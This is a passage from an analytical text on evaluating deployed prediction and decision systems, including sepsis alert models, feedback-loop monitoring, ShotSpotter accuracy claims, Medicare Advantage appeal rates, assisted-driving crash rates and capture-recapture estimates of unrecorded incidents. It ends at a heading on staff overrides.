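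If the invented hospital, for example, retrains the model on data from the year when treatment worked, the new model learns that patients of the flagged kind have a 20% risk. Because the alert threshold is 30%, it no longer flags them. Staff then stop giving them the extra treatment, and their risk rises back to 40%. The retrained model is accurate about patients who receive the treatment, but staff use it to decide who should receive it.

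Harm is harder to notice when a model's measured performance does not fall after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest expected survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. The model therefore discriminates well both before and after deployment.

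Some prognostic scores are meant to influence treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer that are intended to prevent over-treatment of patients with a poor outlook. If doctors end life support because a patient's score is bad, the death counts as a correct prediction. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest*, a review of prognostic scores, names this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy as a general limitation of research on prognosis.

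A change in AUC can still be informative if the evaluator knows how the hospital treated patients before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means in a simple setting, where the model adds one yes-or-no feature to a policy that had treated everybody alike:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
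| Everybody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations restricted to treatments that help on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else changes. Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the table is more useful as a warning against reading a high AUC as success than as a test to apply on a ward.

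*Calibration* is the match between stated risks and observed rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Under the proof's assumptions, if a vendor's model is as well calibrated after a year of use as it was before, it has changed no outcomes. Poor calibration after deployment doesn't prove that the model changed outcomes, since a change in the patients could also cause it.

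van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from the US and European medicines regulators on monitoring such models concentrates on predictive performance. They would rather have hospitals follow treatment decisions and patient outcomes, ideally in a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen care-givers and not to others.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary warning system. Its first version is a regression that uses the patient's electronic health record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

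*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below what the developer, Epic, had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich), which also reports that Epic disputed the study. They disagreed partly about when sepsis begins. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan), one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

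Doctors don't wait for a patient to meet the formal criteria for sepsis before they act. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient looks septic and orders a blood culture at 2:00. The order enters the record, and the model's sepsis score rises at 2:20. The patient meets the criteria at 3:00. An evaluation that counts every score before 3:00 credits the model with a 40-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. This is *label leakage*, in which information about the answer enters the data that the model uses to predict it.

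Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that staff had begun to suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, with different scores excluded.

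| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so before staff had responded, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

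Some of the fall occurs because the record holds less data early in a stay, which has nothing to do with staff suspicion. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. When they excluded scores after the first order, this model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On a crude reading, about 0.09 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 comes from the harder task and 0.06 from its reliance on the orders. The scoring method may also have contributed, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period they examined. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more time to receive a high score by chance.

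The study covers one medical centre, and an order is only a proxy for suspicion, since doctors also order lactate tests and antibiotics for other reasons. But its result agrees with other findings that Kamran and colleagues cite. Wong and colleagues found that scores often crossed the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate, and a separate study found that the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's reply that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. Such evidence would be relevant to whether the alerts helped, which accuracy figures can't establish or rule out.

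Performativity can lower a model's measured accuracy, because an alert that leads to treatment that prevents sepsis is counted as a false alarm. Label leakage can raise it, because the model can pick up sepsis from the doctors' orders. The alerts probably had little influence on accuracy in the Michigan data, since an earlier study that excluded stays eligible for alerts found similar accuracy.

Published AUCs for the first version of the Epic sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Leakage is one reason for such variation, and differences between hospitals are another. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker.

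Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the model's inputs still include medication and procedures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, with many alerts for patients who did not have sepsis. This is well above the first version's 0.63, but the first version also reached 0.87 when every score until discharge was counted, so the range alone does not establish that the new version warns doctors of anything they had not already suspected.

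### Adjusting for treatment

Some warning systems change what doctors do. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts led doctors to order antibiotics more often and sooner. Researchers found that it reduced deaths in hospital. To check whether such a system's predictions are still right, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened to patients without the extra treatment. The evaluator can observe this directly only in untreated patients, who are mostly at low risk.

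Evaluators usually adjust for treatment by counting treated patients' outcomes without treatment as missing, then reweighting as they do for other missing outcomes. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 flagged patients in the hypothetical hospital are frail, with a 60% risk without treatment, and the other 500 are sturdier, with a 20% risk. Doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the sturdier ones, and treatment halves the risk.

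| | Patients | Untreated | Complications among the untreated | Weight | Weighted complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 500 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Sturdy | 500 | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 140 | | 400 |

The complication rate among all flagged patients is 27%, and among the untreated ones 28%. Either figure would suggest that the model's 40% is far too high. The adjustment takes three steps:

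1. Estimate each patient's chance of treatment from the recorded facts, including the model's score.
2. Weight each untreated patient by 1 divided by the chance of going untreated, which recovers the 40%.
3. Repeat the calculation as new patients arrive, and raise an alarm when the gap between prediction and outcome has grown too large to be chance.

For the last step, statisticians often use a *cumulative sum chart*. It adds up the shortfalls in performance over whichever recent run of patients looks worst and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The evaluator sets the limit according to how many false alarms the hospital will tolerate.

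*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The doctor sees the predicted risk and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. If doctors tend to book follow-ups for high-risk patients and the follow-ups work, fewer of those patients are readmitted, so the model's high-risk predictions look less reliable than they are and its low-risk predictions look more reliable.

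Feng and colleagues considered three standards that a monitor might enforce. One requires the model's positive and negative predictions to be right at least a set share of the time on average. Another requires the same within each of several named groups of patients. The strictest requires that the stated risks be no more extreme than the true rates in any group, beyond a small tolerance. Each standard can use ordinary data, where doctors choose who gets a follow-up, or data in which follow-ups are assigned at random. Feng and colleagues compared the six resulting designs with a naive monitor that ignores treatment.

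The comparison simulated twelve settings. In each, the true risks jumped after the 500th patient, and the charts had a 10% limit on false alarms over 4,000 patients. The naive monitor gave the fastest alarm when the change affected everybody, partly because its figures had already dropped when the hospital started using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the six adjusted designs, those that checked for over-confident risks detected the change most reliably.

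Randomising follow-ups sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up, but slowed it down when the change affected patients without one, because doctors put more patients in that group when they made the choice themselves. The over-confidence check worked about equally well on ordinary and randomised data, and Feng and colleagues considered it reasonable to use ordinary data in this case. The check needs no weights, because the model predicts each patient's risk both with and without a follow-up, and the monitor can compare the patient's outcome with the prediction for the option they received.

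The check assumes that doctors act only on recorded facts. If they act on something that isn't in the record, the check is biased in the same way as reweighting. The design also leaves out other ways the software could affect the data. Feng and colleagues mention that hospitals may readmit a patient from the emergency department more readily because an earlier score marked him as high-risk, so the outcome would partly reflect the prediction. All six designs monitor whether predictions are right. Measuring the model's overall effect on patients' outcomes would take a different kind of randomisation.

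### When staff treat nearly everyone the system flags

Weighting becomes unreliable when doctors follow the model closely. If the invented hospital treated 99% of its frail patients, only five would go untreated, and each would represent a hundred frail patients. Three complications among those five would give the correct estimate of 40% for the flagged group, but two would give 30% and four would give 50%. If doctors treated all the frail patients, there would be no untreated patients to represent them, as with defendants whom every judge detains. Doctors have more reason to follow a more accurate model, so these problems become more likely as accuracy improves.

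In their earlier paper, Feng and colleagues avoid weights by following only the untreated patients and checking whether the outcome rate at a given predicted risk has changed. This works if doctors' choices depend only on recorded facts, or if doctors use unrecorded information but the resulting bias stays constant, because a constant bias cancels when the monitor compares this month with an earlier one. But the bias may change. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on their unrecorded judgement just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%.

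Even with the right assumptions, the method can only detect changes among patients whom doctors leave untreated. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated in proportion to the predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above 50% risk and nearly no one below. Over-trust in the last group delayed the alarm substantially when the model went wrong mostly for high-risk patients, but trust made little difference when the model went wrong at both ends of the risk scale. A hospital that almost always follows its model may therefore see no sign of a problem on its monitoring chart, because the chart omits the patients for whom the model fails.

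Feng and colleagues also tried the method on real records from 2,434 patients at a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the chart gave an alarm in late 2020 and placed the start of the change around May 2020. The researchers list several possible causes, which the chart could not separate: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients came for surgery, and exposure to the virus had affected many patients' health. The test was retrospective and no doctor had used the model, so it tested the alarm but not the adjustment for a model's influence on its own outcomes.

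### Testing whether predictions change outcomes at all

All these adjustments assume that the evaluator already knows that predictions influence outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for this influence, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The tester assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups' outcome rates with a standard significance test. The predictions must be random because patients whom a real model classifies as high-risk have worse outcomes than the others even if nobody reads the prediction, so comparing groups based on the model's own predictions would almost always suggest an effect.

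If the outcome rates after the two predictions are a and b, the number of cases needed in each group is, by their formula,

`N = 3.841 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)`

where 3.841 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 40% and 20%, as in the invented hospital, N is about 40. For 40% and 38% it is about 4,600. These numbers are optimistic, because N is the size at which the expected result only just reaches significance, and a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the cases available. They suggest that where predictions may have subtle effects and a large enough test would be too costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless some other method can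 detect those effects.

The researchers found no dataset collected to study whether predictions change outcomes, so most of their results come from ordinary datasets to which they added artificial effects. On these, the test behaved as the formula predicts, and it needed more cases when one outcome was much more common than the other. Their one real example uses data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a page is not a prediction about anybody, so the example shows that the test works on real data but not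 that predictions change outcomes.

A positive result is more informative than a negative one. The test compares averages, so if a prediction leads staff to help some patients and harm as many others, the averages match and the test detects no effect. Staff behaviour adds another problem, which the paper does not discuss. A hospital could hardly tell doctors at random that patients are in danger, and doctors who noticed that the scores were random would stop acting on them. The test would then detect no effect, even if the doctors would have followed the model's real predictions.

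## Incident, complaint and appeal rates

Many organisations never check a system's decisions against what later happened to each person. They count the incidents, complaints and appeals that reach them. An error has to get through several stages before it adds to that count:

`recorded incidents = N × e × (1 − c) × d × r`

N is the number of cases and e is the share that the system gets wrong. Staff catch a share c of those errors before they do harm. Somebody notices a share d of the remaining harms, and somebody reports a share r of the harms noticed. Here is an invented example:

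| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | | 100,000 |
| The system makes an error | e = 2% | 2,000 |
| Staff miss it | 1 − c = 10% | 200 |
| Somebody notices the harm | d = 50% | 100 |
| Somebody reports it | r = 20% | 20 |

The system got 2% of cases wrong, but the office has recorded incidents in only 0.02%. If staff do not log the errors they fix, the visible fraction is (1 − c) × d × r, or 1%. If they logged half of their 1,800 corrections, the record would contain 920 errors and the visible fraction would be 46%.

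Very different systems can produce the same 20 incidents (again, the figures are invented):

| | Error rate | Caught by staff | Harms noticed and reported | Harms now | Recorded incidents | Harms without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 90% | 10% | 200 | 20 | 2,000 |
| System B | 0.2% | None | 10% | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| System C | 0.2% | 90% | 100% | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Managers who remove the reviewers because there were only 20 incidents cannot tell which of these systems they have. If they have System A, harms rise from 200 to 2,000. They could not have foreseen this from the old incident rate, because it did not measure the system's own errors.

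Recorded incidents would also rise, to 200 if d and r stayed the same, but only after people had been harmed. Both d and r would probably change, however. Reviewers tend to catch obvious errors, so people may notice the 1,800 errors that now reach them more easily than the 200 that always did. If people noticed 80% of the 1,800, the office would record 288 incidents on top of the original 20. But if the reviewers also handled complaints, removing them might reduce r so much that the count hardly changed.

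A change in the count is ambiguous for the same reason. A simpler complaint form might double r, and therefore the count, without any change in the system. The formula also leaves out complaints about correct decisions. If 100 people whom the office had rightly refused also complained, the log would hold 120 entries, six times the number of reported errors.

### Masking by human correction

The reviewers in the example mask the system's error rate, because the good results they produce say little about how the system would do alone. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for this. If "raw" is the system's own success rate and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, then

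`corrected success = raw + (1 − raw) × c`

In his worked example, raw success is 0.667 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, so corrected success is 0.90. He divides the corrected rate by the raw one to get a masking index of 1.35, and concludes that correction makes the system appear 35% more competent than it is.

This overstates the effect, because the system's true success rate in the example is 0.80, and 0.667 is an estimate from records that lose relevance as they age. Azevedo lets the estimate drift towards a starting value of zero, which stands for no demonstrated competence. With new evidence arriving at a rate of 10 and old evidence expiring at a rate of 2, the estimate settles at (10 × 0.80 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 0.667. A starting value of 0.5 would give 0.75 and an index of 1.23. Reviewers raise the true success rate from 0.80 to 0.94, a ratio of 1.175, so half of the reported 35% comes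 from how he estimates competence.

A ratio of success rates is also a poor guide to the effect of review when a system is usually right. In the invented office, reviewers raise success from 98% to 99.8%, which gives an index of 1.018. Yet without them, harms would increase tenfold. Removing reviewers multiplies harms by 1 / (1 − c), where c is the share of errors they catch, whatever the system's error rate. For Azevedo's reviewers, this factor is about 3.3.

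Reviewers often see only some of the outputs, which lowers c, the share of all errors they catch. If they review half of the outputs and catch 70% of the errors in those, c is 0.35. Azevedo uses this relationship to calculate the minimum share of outputs that reviewers must check to meet a target success rate. If a system succeeds 55% of the time without review, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, they must check at least 85% of outputs to reach 80% success. An office could use the same calculation to decide how much review it can safely cut, but it would need the success rate before correction, which a record of corrected results does not contain. Azevedo recommends logging outcomes both before and after correction.

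His tests are mainly simulations that use the model's assumptions, including a fixed catch rate. In one, a rule that set a system's authority based on its corrected success granted 36% too much authority. He also reconstructed a software-delivery workflow with 2,400 items, but describes his validation as "synthetic, not a production study". The formula is simple enough that it does not need the simulations to support it. The simulations do not show how much masking occurs in real offices, where catch rates vary for reasons that the next section covers.

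### ShotSpotter's accuracy claim

ShotSpotter is a gunshot-detection service used in more than 180 American cities, according to company figures in The Conversation (2026). Outdoor sensors pick up loud bangs. Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire and locates the source of the rest. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

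SoundThinking says ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and that 0.5% of its alerts are false. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, confirmed both claims, putting accuracy in 2022 at 97.63% and false alerts at 0.36% of about 270,000. But the audit counted an error only if a police department had reported it and SoundThinking had agreed after its own review. The 0.36% is therefore closer to e × d × r than to e.

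Some departments report far fewer errors than others, and Edgeworth Economics tested whether this affected its accuracy estimate. It either removed the departments at or below the 10th percentile for reporting or assumed that they reported as often as the department at the 10th percentile. The estimate fell by less than 1% in both cases. Because the test adjusts only for the lowest-reporting departments, and only up to a slightly higher rate, it cannot show whether every department leaves most errors unreported.

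Departments may leave errors unreported simply because they cannot recognise them. Officers who find nothing at the scene often cannot tell whether somebody fired and left or somebody set off a firework. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the results of 940 alerts in June 2023:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
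| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

The share of false alerts could be anywhere from 5% to 87%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were false. Even 5% is about 14 times Edgeworth Economics' figure, although that figure covers a different year and many cities.

The police department objected that its records include only what officers found at the scene, and that later evidence may confirm more shootings. This is plausible, but the department does not track later confirmations. SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit had ignored the most important question, which is whether ShotSpotter alerts police to gunfire in real time, helps them respond quickly and saves lives. The company added that the system usually exceeds the 90% accuracy standard in its contract.

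That standard, however, ignores false alerts. According to the New York City Comptroller, the formula is

`published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)`

A false alert counts as a published alert, so it raises the score. In February 2022 the system published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90% without the system detecting any more shootings. If one in five of the 105 alerts had been real, the system would have detected 21 of 51 shootings, or 41%. The count of missed shootings is also incomplete, because the police can report a miss only if they learn of the shooting from a 911 call or a patrol.

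Other cities have published confirmation rates for alerts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021) looked for evidence of gun crime in the police responses, and CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026) reports police counts of shell casings. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) covers a 12-month pilot in North Carolina. The Detroit figure comes from researchers who obtained police data through a public records request and described their study, still under peer review, in The Conversation.

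| City | Alerts | What counts as confirmation | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | Physical evidence, video, witnesses, victims, arrests or a 911 call | 13% |
| Chicago | 50,176 | Evidence of a gun-related offence | 9% |
| Denver, 2020 to June 2026 | 25,217 | Shell casings | 26% |
| Detroit, first deployment | 5,853 | A recovered firearm | 14% |
| Durham, December 2022 to December 2023 | About 1,040 | Confirmed gunfire | 16% |

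The cities cannot be ranked because the definitions differ too much. In Chicago, about 8,300 of the alerts have no recorded outcome, and excluding them would make the share 11%.

Police fail to confirm most 911 calls about gunfire, so a low confirmation rate for alerts does not mean that the unconfirmed alerts were false. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that police closed 25% of alerts as unfounded, compared with 24% of 911 calls. It concluded that alerts and calls were about equally productive, at 63% and 61%, but its productive results included "no report needed", which made up 45% of all alerts and 45% of all calls.

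Durham's figures are less favourable to ShotSpotter. Officers confirmed gunfire for 9% of the alerts without a 911 call, about 28% of the 911 calls without an alert, and about 44% of the incidents with both. Cook and Soliman considered some false alerts likely but could not estimate how many. They also found that ShotSpotter issued alerts for 26 of the 52 known shootings that killed or wounded somebody, while people called 911 about 50 of them. The vendor does not claim to detect indoor or silenced gunfire, but equipment failure or human error accounted for eight of the misses.

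The police can also influence how the vendor classifies a sound. According to the ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, a ShotSpotter expert testified at a 2016 trial that the company had reclassified a helicopter sound as a bullet at a police customer's request. He said such changes happened "all the time". The ACLU is a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, and the testimony is a decade old. The group also reports that the company trains its algorithm using police reports as the correct answers. If so, police mistakes could affect both the software and the measure of its accuracy.

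### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, a form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorization, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before certain treatments. Some insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the published figures do not identify which denials the software influenced. The figures can still illustrate what can be learned about errors from an appeal rate.

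According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Appeals don't establish how many of the insurer's denials were wrong, because nobody appealed 88.5% of them. Of the 11.5% that were appealed, 80.7% were reversed, which is 9.3% of all denials. A critic could cite the first figure as the error rate and an insurer could cite the second, but both leave open whether the unappealed denials were right. If every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate is between 9.3% (if all the unappealed denials were right) and 97.8% (if all of them were wrong).

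Some assumptions would narrow the range, but they are hard to defend. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the 80.7% is too high for people who don't appeal. But somebody with a strong case may also be too ill to appeal, or may pay for the treatment herself. Appeals do not always produce the correct answer. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the original request lacked documents, so the first decision was reasonable given what the insurer had. Since the insurer decides these appeals itself, it may also repeat its mistake.

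Reviewing a random sample of denials would avoid the bias that comes from examining only those that were appealed. In a hypothetical example, independent doctors re-examine 250 randomly chosen denials, appealed or not, and disagree with 50. The estimated error rate would be 20%, with a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way. By contrast, the roughly 380,000 actual reversals in 2024 narrow the error rate only to a range nearly 90 percentage points wide.

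Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, so Kaiser reversed 0.8% of its denials. The average reversal rate for all insurers is more than 11 times as high. Appeals were about seven times as common across all insurers and succeeded about 1.6 times as often, so most of the gap comes from how often people appeal. Kaiser, unusually, runs its own hospitals, and its doctors may settle disagreements before anybody files an appeal.

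The appeal rate also changes over time, rising from 7.5% of denials in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. Insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials throughout. The share of all denials reversed on appeal therefore rose by about half, even though these figures give no sign that the insurers' decisions got worse.

A low appeal rate does not always mean that only the strongest cases were appealed, so an evaluator cannot adjust for it on that assumption. The 2022 figures for traditional, government-run Medicare do fit the assumption. Suppliers and patients appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate.

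Appeals also miss wrongful approvals, since a patient who receives a treatment she did not need has no reason to appeal. An insurer that approved every request would have no appeals, even if many of its approvals were wrong.

The federal agency that runs Medicare is piloting the collection of more detailed data on denials and appeals this year, by plan and type of service, and expects to require it from all plans in 2027. The data should show where denials and appeals are concentrated, but not whether the unappealed denials were right. In January 2026 the agency also began a six-state test of prior authorization using technologies such as artificial intelligence for selected services in traditional Medicare. Appeal counts from that test would also not show whether unappealed denials were right.

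### Crash rates for assisted and driverless cars

Crashes are harder to overlook than wrongful denials, but a crash rate per mile still depends heavily on which miles the car drives, as with California's disengagement reports. If drivers use driver assistance mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer than in cities, the system can look safer than it is.

The following figures are invented:

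| | Motorway miles | City miles | Crashes per million motorway miles | Crashes per million city miles | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistance | 3 million | 7 million | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| With assistance | 9 million | 1 million | 1.25 | 5 | 1.6 |

In this example, assistance raises the crash rate by 25% on both kinds of road, yet the overall crash rate is about half as high with assistance as without it. An evaluator can correct for the difference in roads by applying the assisted crash rates to the unassisted mix of roads. That gives (3 × 1.25 + 7 × 5) / 10 = 3.9 crashes per million miles, against 3.1 without assistance. The same correction works for area, weather, time of day or the age of the car, but only if the records include them for driving both with and without assistance.

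The comparison can also be biased against an automated system. A driverless taxi that works only in a dense city centre could have a higher crash rate than a national average that includes motorways, even if it drives better than people do on the same streets.

A supervising driver also hides the software's errors. Suppose the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the driver prevents 99 of them from causing a crash. The record shows one crash per million miles. If the driver becomes slightly less attentive and prevents only 98, the crash rate doubles, although the software has not changed. Without a driver, there could be up to 100 crashes per million miles. A record from supervised driving is therefore much better evidence for continuing supervised driving than for removing the driver.

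Crash rates also depend on the rules for assigning crashes to the driver or the software. If a driver takes control one second before impact and the log records only whether the software was on at impact, the crash will be attributed to the driver.

The share of crashes reported, r, may also differ between the groups. A person who scrapes a parked car may tell nobody, while a fleet operator with cameras on every vehicle can log the same scrape. Comparing every contact the fleet logs to only the crashes that people report to the police would therefore make the fleet look worse than it is. Evaluators can reduce this difference by comparing only crashes that are hard to leave unreported, such as those that cause serious injuries, but this leaves far fewer events. By the rule of three from the opening section, a fleet with no such crashes in 10 million miles could still have a true rate of up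 to 0.3 per million miles.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

An evaluator with two separate sources of incident reports can estimate how many incidents both missed. The method is called *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. If the sources find a and b incidents, with m in common, then

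`estimated total = a × b / m`

Suppose that complaints reveal 40 incidents and staff reports reveal 30, and that 12 appear in both. Complaints then include 40% of the incidents that staff found (12 of 30). If they also include 40% of all incidents, the total is about 100. The office knows of 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 would be missing from both sources. Because the overlap is only 12, sampling error alone gives the estimated total a range of about 63 to 137.

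The calculation assumes that appearing in one source makes an incident no more or less likely to appear in the other. If staff file reports after reading complaints, more incidents will appear in both sources than would by chance. If 20 incidents appeared in both instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 60, even though the true number of incidents had not changed.

The estimate can also be too low when neither source influences the other, because serious incidents are more likely to appear in both. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents and 100 minor ones, and that each source independently finds half of the serious incidents and a tenth of the minor ones:

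| | Found by complaints | Found by staff | In both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Minor | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Combined | 60 | 60 | 26 | 138 | 200 |

Estimating serious and minor incidents separately gives the right total, but a single estimate from the combined data misses nearly a third of it. An evaluator can separate incidents only by features that both sources record. Some incidents also have no chance of appearing in either source. If the system had treated another 200 people wrongly and they never learned of it, the estimates would be the same.

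The estimate is too high when appearing in one source makes an incident less likely to appear in the other. For example, staff might decide that a complaint already covers a case and not file a report. In the first example, an overlap of 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 200.

In Durham, for example, the police learned of 26% of 282 confirmed shootings through ShotSpotter alone, 34% through both ShotSpotter and 911, and 40% through 911 alone. ShotSpotter therefore reported about 169 shootings and 911 callers about 209, including 96 reported by both. The formula gives 169 × 209 / 96, or about 368 shootings in total, so the police would have missed about 86.

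That number is probably too low. People called 911 about 96% of the known shootings that injured someone, but only about 57% of the confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter detected, so the chance of a call seems to depend on the type of shooting. If the gunfire that prompts calls is also easier for sensors to detect, calls and detections overlap more than they would if they were independent, which lowers the estimate. The estimate also leaves out shootings for which officers would have found no evidence.

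ShotSpotter may also influence how many people call 911, which could push the estimate the other way. The researchers told The Conversation that 911 calls about gunfire in the parts of Detroit with sensors initially fell by 47%, then returned to earlier levels after about a year. Pittsburgh's City Controller reported a 50% drop since 2014, when the city first installed the system. Cook and Soliman found little change in Durham. If a third of the Durham residents who called about shootings that ShotSpotter also detected had relied on the sensors instead of calling, the overlap would have been 64 and the estimate about 467, even though the shootings were the same. A city that measured gun violence by 911 calls could also mistake such a drop for a fall in shootings. Comparing areas with and without sensors, before and after installation, helps to distinguish a drop in calls from a drop in shootings.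 The Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) used this design in Fayetteville.

Treating one source as the truth causes a different error. Edgeworth Economics cites a Brookings Institution report, based on ShotSpotter data, for the claim that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. If the report counts every alert as gunfire, it counts fireworks that trigger an alert but no 911 call as unreported shootings. In Durham, 79% of ShotSpotter's alerts came without a 911 call, compared with 43% of its confirmed shootings. The 43% figure may understate how much gunfire goes unreported, because police can confirm a shooting more easily when a caller tells them where to look.

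## Staff judgements and the human baseline

Staff who work with a system every day supply four kinds of evidence about it. They override its outputs, provide the correct answers that evaluators score it against, and say whether it helps them. Their performance without the system is also the *human baseline* to which evaluators compare the system's. Using the system can change what staff do and believe, and so change all four kinds of evidence.

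### Overrides

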